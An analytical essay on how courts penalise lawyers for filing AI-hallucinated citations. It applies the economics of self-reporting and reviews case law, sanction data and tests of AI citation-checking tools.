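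Checking for violations can also make a firm more likely to be caught. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies firms that check their own compliance with pollution law. An internal audit leaves behind documents and informed employees, which make any violation the firm does not fix easier for a regulator to find. When the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its plant in Golden, Colorado, it discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for a violation it would never have known about without the company's review. Coors could have expected to pay almost nothing if it had stayed silent, so disclosure would have been worthwhile only if the penalty for a reported violation was about zero. A frontier AI developer that finds a dangerous behaviour in its own private tests may be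 in much the same position.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to fine firms more heavily if they did not audit themselves. Suppose a violation does $3,000 of harm, and the regulator catches 30% of the firms that audited themselves and 15% of those that did not. A $10,000 fine for firms that audited and a $20,000 fine for those that didn't both come to $3,000 on average, so auditing no longer adds to a firm's expected fine. Firms that audited would get the lower fine even if they did not report what they found.

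Regulators usually can't see whether a firm looked, but they can see how they caught it. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, a revealing document turns up in 70% of the cases against firms that audited themselves and in 20% of the cases against firms that did not. A fine of $4,000 when there is such a document and $24,000 when there isn't costs both kinds of firm $3,000 on average. (The paper gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the averages match only at one and a third times the harm.)

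Most prosecutors would find such a rule odd, since a document showing that a firm knew about a violation normally counts against the firm. Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose an extra fine, which they call "inverse negligence", for harm that a firm would have fixed if it had known about it. This suits false citations well, because it is easy to look up a case in a legal database, and few lawyers would leave an invented one in a brief once they had found it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy also rewarded firms for looking for violations. It waived the entire punitive part of a fine for violations found through systematic audits, but only 75% of it for others.

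Friesen and Gangadharan cite Murphy and Stranlund, who found that voluntary disclosure can work when firms may not know whether they are complying, but only if penalties fall within a certain range and firms have information about their own compliance.

### Penalties that the judge does not control

Suppose only $2,500 of the $10,000 is the fine, and the other $7,500 is the cost of a bar complaint and lost work. Even if the judge waives the whole fine, a lawyer who reports her mistake still loses $7,500, three times what hiding it would cost her. A judge who wants lawyers to report may therefore have to keep their names out of published orders or ask the bar to apply the same discount.

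Reporting a mistake may also lead other people to make claims. If reporting the error would lead her client to demand $2,000 in compensation, and hiding it leaves a 10% chance of the same demand, the ceiling on f falls from $2,500 to $700. If the client would demand $3,000, no positive penalty would be low enough to get her to report. By the time Pfaff and Sanchirico wrote, 21 US states had responded to the fear of such claims with laws that kept environmental audits out of evidence to some degree. These laws encourage auditing, but they can make it harder for victims to prove what happened to them. An authority that sets the fine could instead subtract any compensation the violator has already paid, though this offsets the compensation only up to the size of the fine.

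The authority may break its promise of a lower penalty. Once it has the lawyer's confession, it could impose the full penalty with no further investigation. If the reported penalty f is $1,000, she should report only if she is more than about 83% sure that the court will keep its word. If f is $2,000, she has to be about 94% sure. A smaller reported penalty therefore makes reporting worthwhile even for a lawyer who trusts the court less. Publishing the figure also helps, because a lawyer can hold a court to a number more easily than to the *Fletcher* court's remark that it would probably have imposed less on someone more forthcoming.

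The threat to people who stay silent must also be believable. If everyone reported, audits would seem like a waste of money, and the agency would be tempted to stop them. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare the agency to a peacetime army that must stay ready even when it has nobody to fight. They point out that the need to stay ready limits the savings from self-reporting.

### One report can lead to others

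A lawyer who reports one error may have made others. If her report prompts the judge to check her other filings, and this raises the chance of a $10,000 penalty for one of them from 10% to 40%, the expected cost of reporting rises by $3,000. That increase alone is more than the expected cost of hiding the error she was going to report. Reports would therefore come from lawyers who had made a single mistake and not from those who make them often.

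Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that if a regulator promised never to investigate firms that report their own violations, firms might disclose only minor ones in the hope that the regulator would leave the serious ones alone. A firm that had not checked for violations at all might even make up a moderate one to avoid investigation.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of violation, reporting any violation lowers the chance of being examined, but only reporting the most serious one removes it. Suppose that the penalty is $3,000 for reporting the most serious violation and $1,000 for reporting a minor one, and that someone caught lying pays $10,000 in total. The authority should then examine 30% of the people who report nothing, about 22% of those who report the minor violation, and none of those who report the serious one.

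An authority could also let people report everything they find in one audit for a single reduced penalty. The Mississippi judge, by contrast, treated the errors that the local lawyer's audit uncovered as proof of a pattern.

### A licence to be careless?

A discount can encourage people to file first and check later if f is too small. Suppose a lawyer always spots her mistakes after filing and always reports them. Any f above $167, the expected penalty that made checking worthwhile in the earlier example, still gives her a reason to check before filing. If f were zero, she could make the court wait for the correction without paying anything.

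There is some reason to set f near the bottom of the range from $167 to $2,500. On the same assumptions, an f above $300 would lead the colleague who saves only $180 by using AI to give up the tool. But people could more easily abuse a low f by reporting the same failure again and again. The EPA's policy excluded repeated violations, and a court could similarly offer the discount only once.

Friehe (2006), in *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, argues that fairness is a reason for a discount. It may seem unfair for two lawyers to pay such different amounts for the same mistake, but people also find it unfair when the guilty escape. In Friehe's model, some discount is worthwhile even if it saves no money on policing and society dislikes treating equal offenders differently. A discount of a few dollars creates almost no inequality, but it leads some people to report who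 might otherwise have paid nothing. Savings on policing justify a larger discount.

The argument justifies a discount, but not specifically one of three-quarters of the penalty. Friehe measures unequal treatment by comparing what a reporter pays with what a silent offender pays on average. When f is $2,400, that gap is only $100. People who read about the two lawyers in the news would instead compare $2,400 with $10,000.

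## Have court sanctions made false AI citations rarer?

Since 2023, courts have penalised lawyers for citing invented cases, so we can now compare the theory with more than three years of results.

The New York fine of June 2023, mentioned at the start, came in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee. In March 2023 his lawyers filed the brief with the invented cases. Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of them, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions. They submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written, and began to admit the truth only in late May.

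In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel (2023) found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Rule 11 limits a penalty to what is needed to deter the same lawyers and others like them. Castel thought these two were unlikely to do it again, since they were embarrassed and remorseful, had clean disciplinary records and had already suffered a lot of publicity. He set the penalty at $5,000, which he called "sufficient but not more than necessary" to deter them and other lawyers. He also ordered them and their firm to write to their client and to the judges whom ChatGPT had credited with the fake opinions.

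The case also warned other lawyers about the tool. One of the two lawyers testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", and a fine can't deter someone who doesn't know he is taking a risk. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In May 2025, he called his earlier view naive and linked to Charlotin's database of such cases, which then listed about 120.

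### What the database counts

By October 2026, Charlotin's list contained 2,203 decisions, 1,264 of them from that year, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). The list includes decisions from courts and tribunals anywhere in the world that discuss AI use in more than a passing remark.

An entry in the database doesn't necessarily mean that anyone paid a fine, though. Vaquill, which analysed a download of the database on 12 October 2026, notes that it includes warnings and orders to explain. Even the use of AI is often inferred. In about four-fifths of the US entries that involve lawyers, the field for the AI tool reads "Implied" or "Unidentified". Vaquill's yearly counts of US entries that involve lawyers are the closest thing to a record of how lawyers have behaved since *Mata*.

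| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | |
| 2024 | 14 | 3.5 times as many |
| 2025 | 207 | about 15 times as many |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 | about 2.3 times as many, if the pace holds |

Someone who wanted to credit sanctions could point out that growth slowed sharply in 2026. It would be a mistake to lean on that.

The press discovered the database in the spring of 2025, so Charlotin probably collected the 2023 and 2024 cases after the fact and missed more of them. That would exaggerate the jump in 2025.

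Counts for recent months are too low because decisions take time to reach the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 in late December 2025. By October 2026 the database held 939 decisions from before 2026, so more than 200 had been added later. A court that raised its penalties this autumn and checked the count at Christmas could see a drop that later entries would erase.

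Lawyers are also the smaller group. They were involved in 587 of the 1,492 US entries in October 2026, while 885 entries concerned people who represented themselves. Judges mostly let people without a lawyer off with a warning or no recorded consequence. Of 50 consecutive decisions that Charlotin lists from 4 to 17 November 2025, 21 concerned Americans without a lawyer. One had to pay a $100 penalty, ten got a warning, and for eight the database records no consequence. Someone arguing their only lawsuit has no licence to lose and little reason to read about other people's sanctions, so the penalties for lawyers can hardly have affected them.

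### Bigger penalties, for some

In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, decided that fines like Castel's had failed. Her order in *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) concerns two motions by lawyers defending the state's former prison commissioner. A prisoner suing him noticed that the motions contained false citations. A partner at the commissioner's law firm had taken the citations from ChatGPT without checking them, although the firm had required full checks of AI research since June 2023.

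Manasco reviewed earlier cases, in which most fines were between $500 and $5,000. If fines and embarrassment worked, she reasoned, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She added that a fine means little to lawyers whose client learns of the misconduct and keeps them on, as the Alabama agency had. So she disqualified three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly, referred them to the bar and made them send her order to the clients, opponents and judges in all their other pending cases. She did not suspend them, partly because outside investigators' review of their earlier filings had reassured her.

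In March 2026, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and neighbouring states also concluded that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate", pointing to the continuing stream of cases (Bush, 2026). In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, it fined two lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, and ordered them to pay the city's legal fees and twice its costs.

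But *Whiting* is a poor guide to what an ordinary careless lawyer would pay. The misconduct spanned three appeals. Both lawyers had previously been disciplined for dishonesty, and when the court asked them to explain the citations, they accused it of harassment. They never told the court whether they had used AI, and Bush did not find that they had.

Other judges have gone beyond fines too. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case by ruling against the offending lawyer's side, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed the lawyers on both sides. In June 2026 a federal appeals court in the West suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and ordered each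 to pay $2,500.

The typical fine has risen less than the headline cases suggest. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Among those, the median was $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*, and the largest was about $110,000. These figures include orders to pay the other side's legal fees, so the median fine may be lower. Sanctions have become more severe since 2023 mostly through disqualifications, suspensions and a few very large awards.

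### Why the count cannot settle it

The number of cases doesn't show whether small fines deter, though Manasco and Bush both took it as proof that they do not. There would be many cases even if small fines had prevented half of the false citations. Penalties aim to reduce how many AI-drafted filings lawyers fail to check, but the number of cases also depends on how many filings lawyers draft with AI, how often the tool invents something, and how often a court notices and writes about it.

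The numbers below are made up, though they end close to the real counts for 2024 and 2025.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings that lawyers draft with AI | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Share they do not check | 30% | 20% |
| Unchecked filings with a false citation (5%) | 150 | 600 |
| Share that courts find and write about | 10% | 35% |
| Decisions in the database | 15 | 210 |

In this example, sanctions cut the share of careless filings by a third. Without them, there would have been 900 false filings and 315 decisions in the second year. Anyone who looked only at the last row would wrongly conclude that sanctions had failed.

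The other three factors have probably all changed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, but the practice has clearly spread. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) cites a Northwestern University study in which more than 60% of federal judges said they used AI tools in their work. Easier drafting may also lead people to file more.

The tools' error rates have also changed, and not always for the better. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. The earliest invented or garbled around 25% of its citations. The best version from mid-2024 did so for 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did so for 6.57%. A lawyer who used free ChatGPT and never checked its citations would have filed about five times as many false ones per hundred in late 2025 as in mid-2024, without being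 any less careful. The newer models also put more citations into each document. Paid specialist tools make errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that look up real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Courts are also looking harder for false citations. ABA Journal reports that judges now criticise lawyers who fail to catch an opponent's fake cases. A Minneapolis court called one lawyer's failure "troubling" and said that lawyers must at least run a basic check on the other side's citations, though it did not punish him. When lawyers run these checks, a larger share of errors ends up in the database. The count could later fall, even if lawyers are just as careless, if judges tire of the subject and mention it only in passing.

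### A comparison that would tell

To find out whether heavier penalties work, researchers would have to compare courts that raised them with similar courts that did not. They would need random audits of each court, like the one described earlier, from before and after the change.

Suppose 1% of briefs in each of two courts contain a false citation. One court then begins disqualifying lawyers, while the other keeps to small fines. A year later, the rate is 1.2% in the first court and 2% in the second. False citations have become more common in both, but the tougher penalty has probably prevented many. Detecting this effect would take large samples. With 2,000 briefs from each court in each period, the second court would have 16 more briefs with false citations than the first after the change, which could easily be luck. With 5,000, the difference would be 40, which is much less likely to be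 chance.

Even that design has weaknesses. Courts tend to impose harsher penalties after a run of bad cases, and such runs often end on their own. Lawyers also practise in several courts and read the same news, so a disqualification in Alabama may make lawyers in Georgia more careful, which would make the penalty's effect look smaller. And a fall in false citations might mean that lawyers had started checking them or that they had stopped using AI.

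Nobody seems to have published a study of whether court sanctions have made false AI citations rarer. Legalytics' *After the Hallucination* reviews 100 recently resolved cases from Charlotin's database, but it covers how courts responded to false citations already in the record, so it has no information about lawyers who weren't caught.

Self-represented people can serve as a rough control group because they have faced much milder penalties. If sanctions restrained lawyers, the lawyers' share of the US entries should shrink over time. Lawyers accounted for 13 of 34 entries (38%) in a two-week run of decisions from November 2025, and for 39% of all US entries to October 2026. These figures show no sign of a shrinking share, but two weeks is a small sample, and self-represented people may have taken up AI at a different speed.

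The legal writer Bryan Garner thinks that financial penalties get people's attention, and that a lawyer who has paid such a sanction is unlikely to skip the check again. He may well be right about those lawyers, and a search of the database for repeat names could test this. But the search wouldn't show whether fining one lawyer changes what thousands of others do.

### Does certainty matter more than size?

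There is no direct evidence, so the best available evidence is research on other kinds of rule-breaking. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of crime studies and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Posting police where crime was concentrated, so that arrest looked likely, did a good deal more than lengthening already long prison sentences, which had little effect. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 review of the economic research. They suggested that people respond most to immediate and obvious consequences, and a long sentence mostly lies far in the future.

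By that standard, sanctions for false citations look weak. Only about 27% of the US lawyers' entries record a payment of more than $1, and the median payment is $3,000, so a lawyer whose false citation reaches the database pays very roughly $800 on average. A few huge awards push the true average higher. The lawyer in the earlier example began checking her citations once she expected to lose about $167. For fines alone to create that expected loss, courts would have to write about a little over one in five false citations. They may write about fewer, though bar complaints and lost work would make up some of the difference.

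The crime research may not apply to court sanctions for false AI citations. Much of the evidence on severity comes from adding years to sentences that were already long, so moving from a $1,000 fine to disqualification could still deter lawyers. Most people in those studies also knew they were breaking the law, while lawyers who trust a chatbot usually don't know they are breaking a rule.

The finding about immediate consequences seems more likely to carry over. A lawyer working late at night is probably not thinking about a judge in Alabama, but a message from the court's filing system that it is about to check her citations would reach her while she could still fix them.

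### When a small fine becomes a price

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, suggests that a small fine can be worse than none. For four weeks, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini only counted how many parents collected their children late. Six of the centres then began charging 10 shekels, about $3, to parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, lateness at the six centres roughly doubled. It stayed at that level after they dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

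Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, but treated the extra time as something they could buy once there was a charge. Or they may not have known what the centre would do about lateness, and learned from the charge that the worst they faced was a small fine.

The first explanation fits lawyers badly. The parents chose to be late and got something for their money, whereas lawyers do not set out to file fake citations, and their fine usually comes with a public order that a client can find. The explanation fits better where the penalty is predictable and private. A firm that can settle the matter by quietly paying the other side's fees might come to treat them as a running cost. Manasco seems to have had something like this in mind when she wrote that a sanction must make misuse of AI "unprofitable".

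The second explanation fits the court sanctions well. Before *Mata*, lawyers did not know how a court would punish someone for citing invented cases, and many would probably have guessed something worse than a share of a $5,000 fine. Each later order that copied the figure confirmed it as the usual penalty. If lawyers came to expect small fines as a result, the early restraint may have made the problem slightly worse, and courts will need time to change those expectations. However, the experiment compared a small fine with no fine, so it does not show that a large fine would fail. It also covered only ten centres for twenty weeks.

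### What the checking software can catch

The chance of discovery is changing in any case, because software can now check citations. The Princeton researchers built their 2026 benchmark from excerpts of real appeal briefs written before ChatGPT, planting errors in half of them, and added AI-written descriptions of court rulings. GPT-5, a model from 2025, caught 84.4% of the errors when it could search legal databases. It was good at spotting cases that did not exist and names attached to the wrong case. It caught about 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers.

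It raised a lot of false alarms. It scored 55.0% on a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. The proportion could be higher in real use, because real briefs contain fewer errors than the test did. Suppose a court screens 10,000 citations, 50 of them false, with a program that catches 45 of the false ones and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. It will produce 199 false alarms. A clerk can clear most of those in a minute each, but a judge who demanded that lawyers explain every flag would mostly frighten careful people.

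Some of the program's failures came from missing information. Many decisions and page numbers are in databases that charge for access, which also puts people without a lawyer at a disadvantage. Newer models may do better. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that checkers are improving but are not yet good enough for a task that tolerates so few errors.

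Demir tested models from 2026 on the harder problem of judging whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. This problem is increasingly important, since 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. The test gives a model a passage from a court opinion and five summaries, and asks which one describes the cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right summary with a wrong one and added the option "none of these". The six ordinary language models picked a wrong summary in 38% to 86% of those questions. A model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%, but it also rejected 26% of the questions that had a right answer. Demir halved the wrong citations by accepting the best ordinary model's answer only when a second model of Jev's kind agreed.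 Models of that kind cost less than seven cents per thousand questions.

If software cuts the cost of the lawyer's check from $150 to $30, the expected penalty needed to make her check falls from about $167 to $33. For her, that encourages checking as much as multiplying every fine by five would, without giving her a new reason to hide mistakes.

The second benefit is that a program will find an invented case in a public brief whether or not the lawyer has tried to hide it, so this kind of detection gives her little reason to start hiding mistakes. Misdescribed cases are different because a lawyer can always say she read the decision differently.

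Courts could run such a check when a brief arrives and give the lawyer a day to correct any false citations. If they instead wait and punish lawyers for what the software finds, the number of cases in the database will jump in the first year, even if lawyers have become more careful. A judge who reasons as Manasco and Bush did would take the jump as a reason to raise the penalties again.

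## Does it pay a lawyer to admit the mistake?

In 2026 a patent lawyer in Delaware discovered that a brief he had filed argued for positions his client had never taken. He had drafted part of it with an AI system, edited the draft by jumping between sections, and missed a page. He told the lawyers on the other side, and the two sides wrote to the court together. Judge Choe-Groves ordered him to explain why she should not sanction him, held a hearing in August, and gave him only a warning. She did not name him in her opinion, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, and explained that she was lenient because he had taken full responsibility and disclosed the errors quickly.

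Self-reports like this one are rare in the published orders. Nearly all the other lawyers admitted nothing until a judge or an opponent had found the problem. Their cases give some idea of how much candour reduces a penalty, but very little idea of the penalty for reporting an error that nobody had noticed. Even the Delaware case is a weak guide, because Choe-Groves also stressed that it did not involve invented cases.

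The table compares his case with seven others, roughly in order of how soon the lawyer admitted the mistake. *Wadsworth* is the Wyoming case with eight invented decisions. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would likely have received a lighter sanction. *United States v. Farris* (2026) and *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) are federal appeals decisions, from the Sixth and Ninth Circuits. *Doiban* and *Couvrette* are from Oregon. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reprints much of the *Doiban* opinion. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) follows *Couvrette* from the first brief to the appeal and summarises *Crabill*, a Colorado disciplinary case.

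| Case | False material | When the lawyer admitted AI use | The court on candour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Disruptive Resources*, 2026 | Wrong arguments, no fake cases | Before the court asked | Took full responsibility, disclosed quickly | Warning only |
| *Wadsworth*, 2025 | 8 fake cases | After the judge's order to explain | Honesty was a mitigating fact | Drafter: $3,000 and removal. Two other signers: $1,000 each |
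| *Farris*, 2026 | 3 false quotations, 2 misdescribed cases | In his first reply to the court | Judges appreciated his candour | No pay, removal, referral for possible discipline |
| *Crabill*, 2023 | False citations, number not given | Six days after blaming an intern | He had blamed the intern falsely | Suspension of a year and a day, 90 days to serve |
| *Fletcher*, 2026 | 16 false quotations, 5 other misstatements | In her second reply, and only in part | She "misled, evaded" | $2,500 |
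| *LNU*, 2026 | 2 fake cases, 3 false quotations, 2 misdescribed cases, plus 5 fake citations in other appeals | As "possible", after three denials | "Repeated failure of candor" | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| *Doiban*, 2026 | At least 15 fake cases and 9 false quotations | Admitted the errors after seven months, and blamed a search engine | He "minimized the gravity of the situation" | $10,000 |
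| *Couvrette*, 2025–26 | 15 fake cases, 8 false quotations | Never | "Attempted a coverup" | $110,204.38 from two lawyers, and the case dismissed |

### What owning up bought

After the judge caught them, the Wyoming lawyers withdrew the motions and told the truth. Justia's *Judge Fines Three Lawyers for Citing AI-Generated Fake Cases* reports that they also paid the other side's fees for answering the motions and adopted new policies and training. The judge still removed the drafter, calling this the least severe punishment that would deter future misconduct. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* reports that he based the $3,000 fine on the number of fake cases compared with real ones, the lawyer's access to proper research tools, and how long the profession had known about the problem. None of those factors concerns what the lawyer did after the judge challenged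 him, and the judge never said what the fine would have been without the lawyer's honesty.

In *Farris*, the judges became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", after an AI product of the legal research service Westlaw. They then found three quotations that appeared in no legal authority. The lawyer, appointed to represent a defendant in a drug case, replied on time. He admitted that AI had drafted both of his briefs and that he had not checked them properly. He had no disciplinary record in 40 years. The court thanked him for his candour, refused to pay him for the appeal, took him off the case, sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar, and asked its own chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings.

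Three weeks earlier, the same court had fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting*. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) shows that they had responded to the court's questions with objections, including that the order to explain was void. The lawyer who admitted the mistake paid no fine, but nobody can tell how much of that difference came from candour, because *Whiting* involved far more errors, by lawyers with disciplinary records.

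Some of what happened to the *Farris* lawyer also served to repair the harm rather than punish him. His client needed new briefs from someone the judges could trust, and an apology would not have provided them. But a lawyer deciding whether to confess will still see losing the client as a reason not to.

Other courts have responded differently to similar conduct. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, decided four days before *Farris*. A lawyer had cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation and, at oral argument, denied using AI. The lawyer later wrote to the court to apologise and explain that the cases had come from another brief, which nobody could locate. The court admonished the lawyer and imposed no other sanction. The law firm Kegler Brown compares the two decisions and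 concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to treat lawyers who neglect it.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) covers another candid lawyer, who admitted that she had drafted a brief with AI. She paid $1,000, and the court referred her to Maryland's disciplinary authorities. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, the judge found that a former federal prosecutor had knowingly filed fabricated quotations and lacked candour. The judge wrote that the lawyer would ordinarily have deserved serious sanctions, but gave him only the public reprimand mentioned earlier. Going by these cases alone, a lawyer could not be confident that candour leads to the better result.

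### What denial cost

In *Fletcher*, the lawyer had two chances to explain herself. She first wrote that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe her and sent more questions, and she named six legal databases. The judges searched the case summaries on those sites and found none of the false quotations. Two of the six were AI products. She now admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Elrod concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and had probably also helped with her first reply to the court.

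The lawyer paid $2,500, although a judge in another case had found eight months earlier that she had acted recklessly and had warned her that similar conduct would probably bring a fine. Judge Elrod also cited an older decision that an admonition alone may be enough for an unintentional first offence if the lawyer has already recognised the offence and apologised. Full candour might have spared such a lawyer the fine, but Elrod did not say so.

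*LNU* is the most instructive of the denials, because the lawyers raised the problem themselves. The government's lawyers had not mentioned the fake cases. One of the two lawyers found them while preparing for oral argument, and the other, who had signed the brief, asked the court to let him correct two "typographical errors". He offered real cases that had similar names but did not support his points, and he did not mention the false quotations. When the judges asked about AI at the hearing, his colleague denied three times that anyone had used it, then conceded minutes later that someone might have. The lawyers eventually wrote that someone probably had. Their firm banned AI, but it gave the legal argument to unlicensed law graduates, and neither lawyer normally checked the citations.

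The Ninth Circuit judges inferred that both lawyers had known from the start that the typing-mistake story was false. They wrote that lesser sanctions "may have been warranted" if the first request had disclosed the AI use and apologised for the failure to check. They attributed the suspension to the repeated lack of candour. Few courts have come so close to stating how much a truthful correction would reduce a penalty.

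Suppose a judge questions a lawyer about a mistake. Admitting it costs her $1,000, a denial that the judge sees through costs $2,500, and a denial that the judge believes costs nothing. Lying is then cheaper on average if she has a better than 60% chance of being believed. If a failed lie also brings a six-month suspension that costs her $30,000, lying is cheaper only if that chance is above about 97%. The threat of suspension therefore does much more than the fine to make honesty the better choice, at least for a lawyer who practises regularly in that court.

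The lawyer in *Crabill* was also suspended. He corrected his story about the intern within a week, but he still had to serve 90 days of the suspension and complete two years of probation to avoid the rest. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports a shorter suspension for a California lawyer who had denied that AI caused the errors in her motion. She was suspended for a year, stayed after 30 days.

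*Couvrette* began as a family dispute over a winery. In April 2025 the defendants pointed out two fake cases and suggested that AI had invented them. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer filed a list of corrections that did not deal with the fake cases, and a week later he filed a brief with six more. In late May he filed amended briefs, which deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims with nothing to support them. The judge called this a coverup. He also thought the plaintiff herself had probably used the AI to draft the briefs, and since nobody explained what had happened, he counted that against her when he dismissed the case.

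ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes the judge calling the case a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume". But only $15,500 of the $110K was a fine, and the other $94,704.38 (86%) was for the defendants' legal fees. The lead lawyer owed 85% of the fees, and a local lawyer who had left the briefing to him owed the rest.

Fees can work as a concealment premium without a judge having to set the amount in advance. They grow each month the other side spends proving what a lawyer will not admit, and an early admission stops them growing. But they work only if the opponent keeps pursuing the matter and the lawyer can pay. By June 2026 the lead lawyer had not paid even the fine, and the judge had ordered him to show why he should not be held in contempt. In July he told the court that he had never used AI.

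### A price for each fake case

Oregon's courts have gone further than most towards making the size of a sanction predictable. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Lagesen (2025) sanctioned a lawyer $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The lawyer owed $2,000 for two invented cases and one false quotation or statement. He had apologised without clearly explaining how the errors happened, which gave the court little reason to think he would not repeat them. Lagesen called these amounts reasonable, at least for what appears to be a first offence.

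The judge in *Couvrette* adopted the same prices. Fifteen cases at $500 and eight quotations at $1,000 make $15,500.

In *Doiban*, the penalty for fifteen cases and nine quotations would have been at least $16,500 at the rates set in *Ringo*, but the judges imposed $10,000. They reduced it because the lawyer had answered the court before *Ringo* set those rates, and they also credited his detailed explanation and new office procedures. Yet he had known about the problem since April 2025, when the other side's lawyer emailed him about it and then raised it in a footnote. He ignored both, filed another brief without a correction, and said nothing until the judges questioned him in person in November. A 39% reduction after seven months of silence gives lawyers little encouragement to report a mistake in the first week.

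Oregon's prices help compare the other sanctions, even though those courts did not use them. The Wyoming drafter, who was candid, would have owed $4,000 for eight fake cases under Oregon's prices. He paid $3,000, or three-quarters of that. The *Fletcher* lawyer, who was evasive, would have owed at least $16,000 for sixteen false quotations, but she paid $2,500, less than a sixth. A fixed list would have put the two fines in a more sensible order, with the evasive lawyer paying more.

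A list that counts only errors has a serious fault, though, because a lawyer who finds and reports more errors in her own brief pays more. Suppose an opponent has found two false quotations in it, and she finds four more. If she admits only the first two, she pays $2,000 and runs, say, a 40% risk of paying another $4,000, or $3,600 on average. If she admits all six, she pays $6,000. At that risk, she has a financial reason to report the other four only if the court charges less than $400 for each error she finds herself. Neither *Ringo* nor *Doiban* set a lower price for such errors.

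The *Couvrette* judge had a different objection. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer who knows the price might decide that a chatbot's research is worth it. The earlier example partly supports him. If a lawyer has a 30% chance of being fined $500 for one fake case, her expected cost is $150, just under the $167 at which she starts to check her citations. Adding the other side's legal fees solves that problem but makes the total hard to guess for a lawyer deciding whether to confess.

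### Errors that nobody has found yet

Under the earlier assumptions, a lawyer who could hide her error will report it only if the penalty for a reported error is less than a quarter of the full penalty. None of these courts has promised a discount of more than 75%. The clearest figure is the 39% discount in *Doiban*, and only part of that was for anything like candour. The other courts wrote that a lighter sanction was "likely" or "may have been warranted", without saying how much lighter.

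Waiving the fine would not be enough either, because a lawyer can suffer other losses, as the *Farris* lawyer did. These orders give a lawyer with an undiscovered error little reason to report it to the judge. The discount is more useful to a lawyer who has already been caught. She will usually be better off admitting the mistake, mainly because the worst punishments for lying have become so heavy.

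However, published orders probably make early correction look more heavily punished than it is. Under Rule 11's safe harbour, an opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the lawyer and give her 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If she does, the motion goes no further and a judge may never hear of it. The rule does not protect her when the judge finds the problem. Other lawyers presumably notice a bad citation themselves, file a correction, and hear nothing more, so their penalty would be close to zero. Nobody has counted these corrections, and a lawyer working alone who knows only the news stories may not realise that they happen.

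A lawyer can also hide a mistake by correcting it quietly. While the court was considering sanctions in *LNU*, the lawyer who had signed that brief filed a notice in another client's appeal. It listed two citations as "errors" and corrected them without saying that the originals did not exist. The judges held that this was not enough. A lawyer who finds something AI made up in a brief must immediately tell the court and the other side, say what kind of error it is, and explain how it got there.

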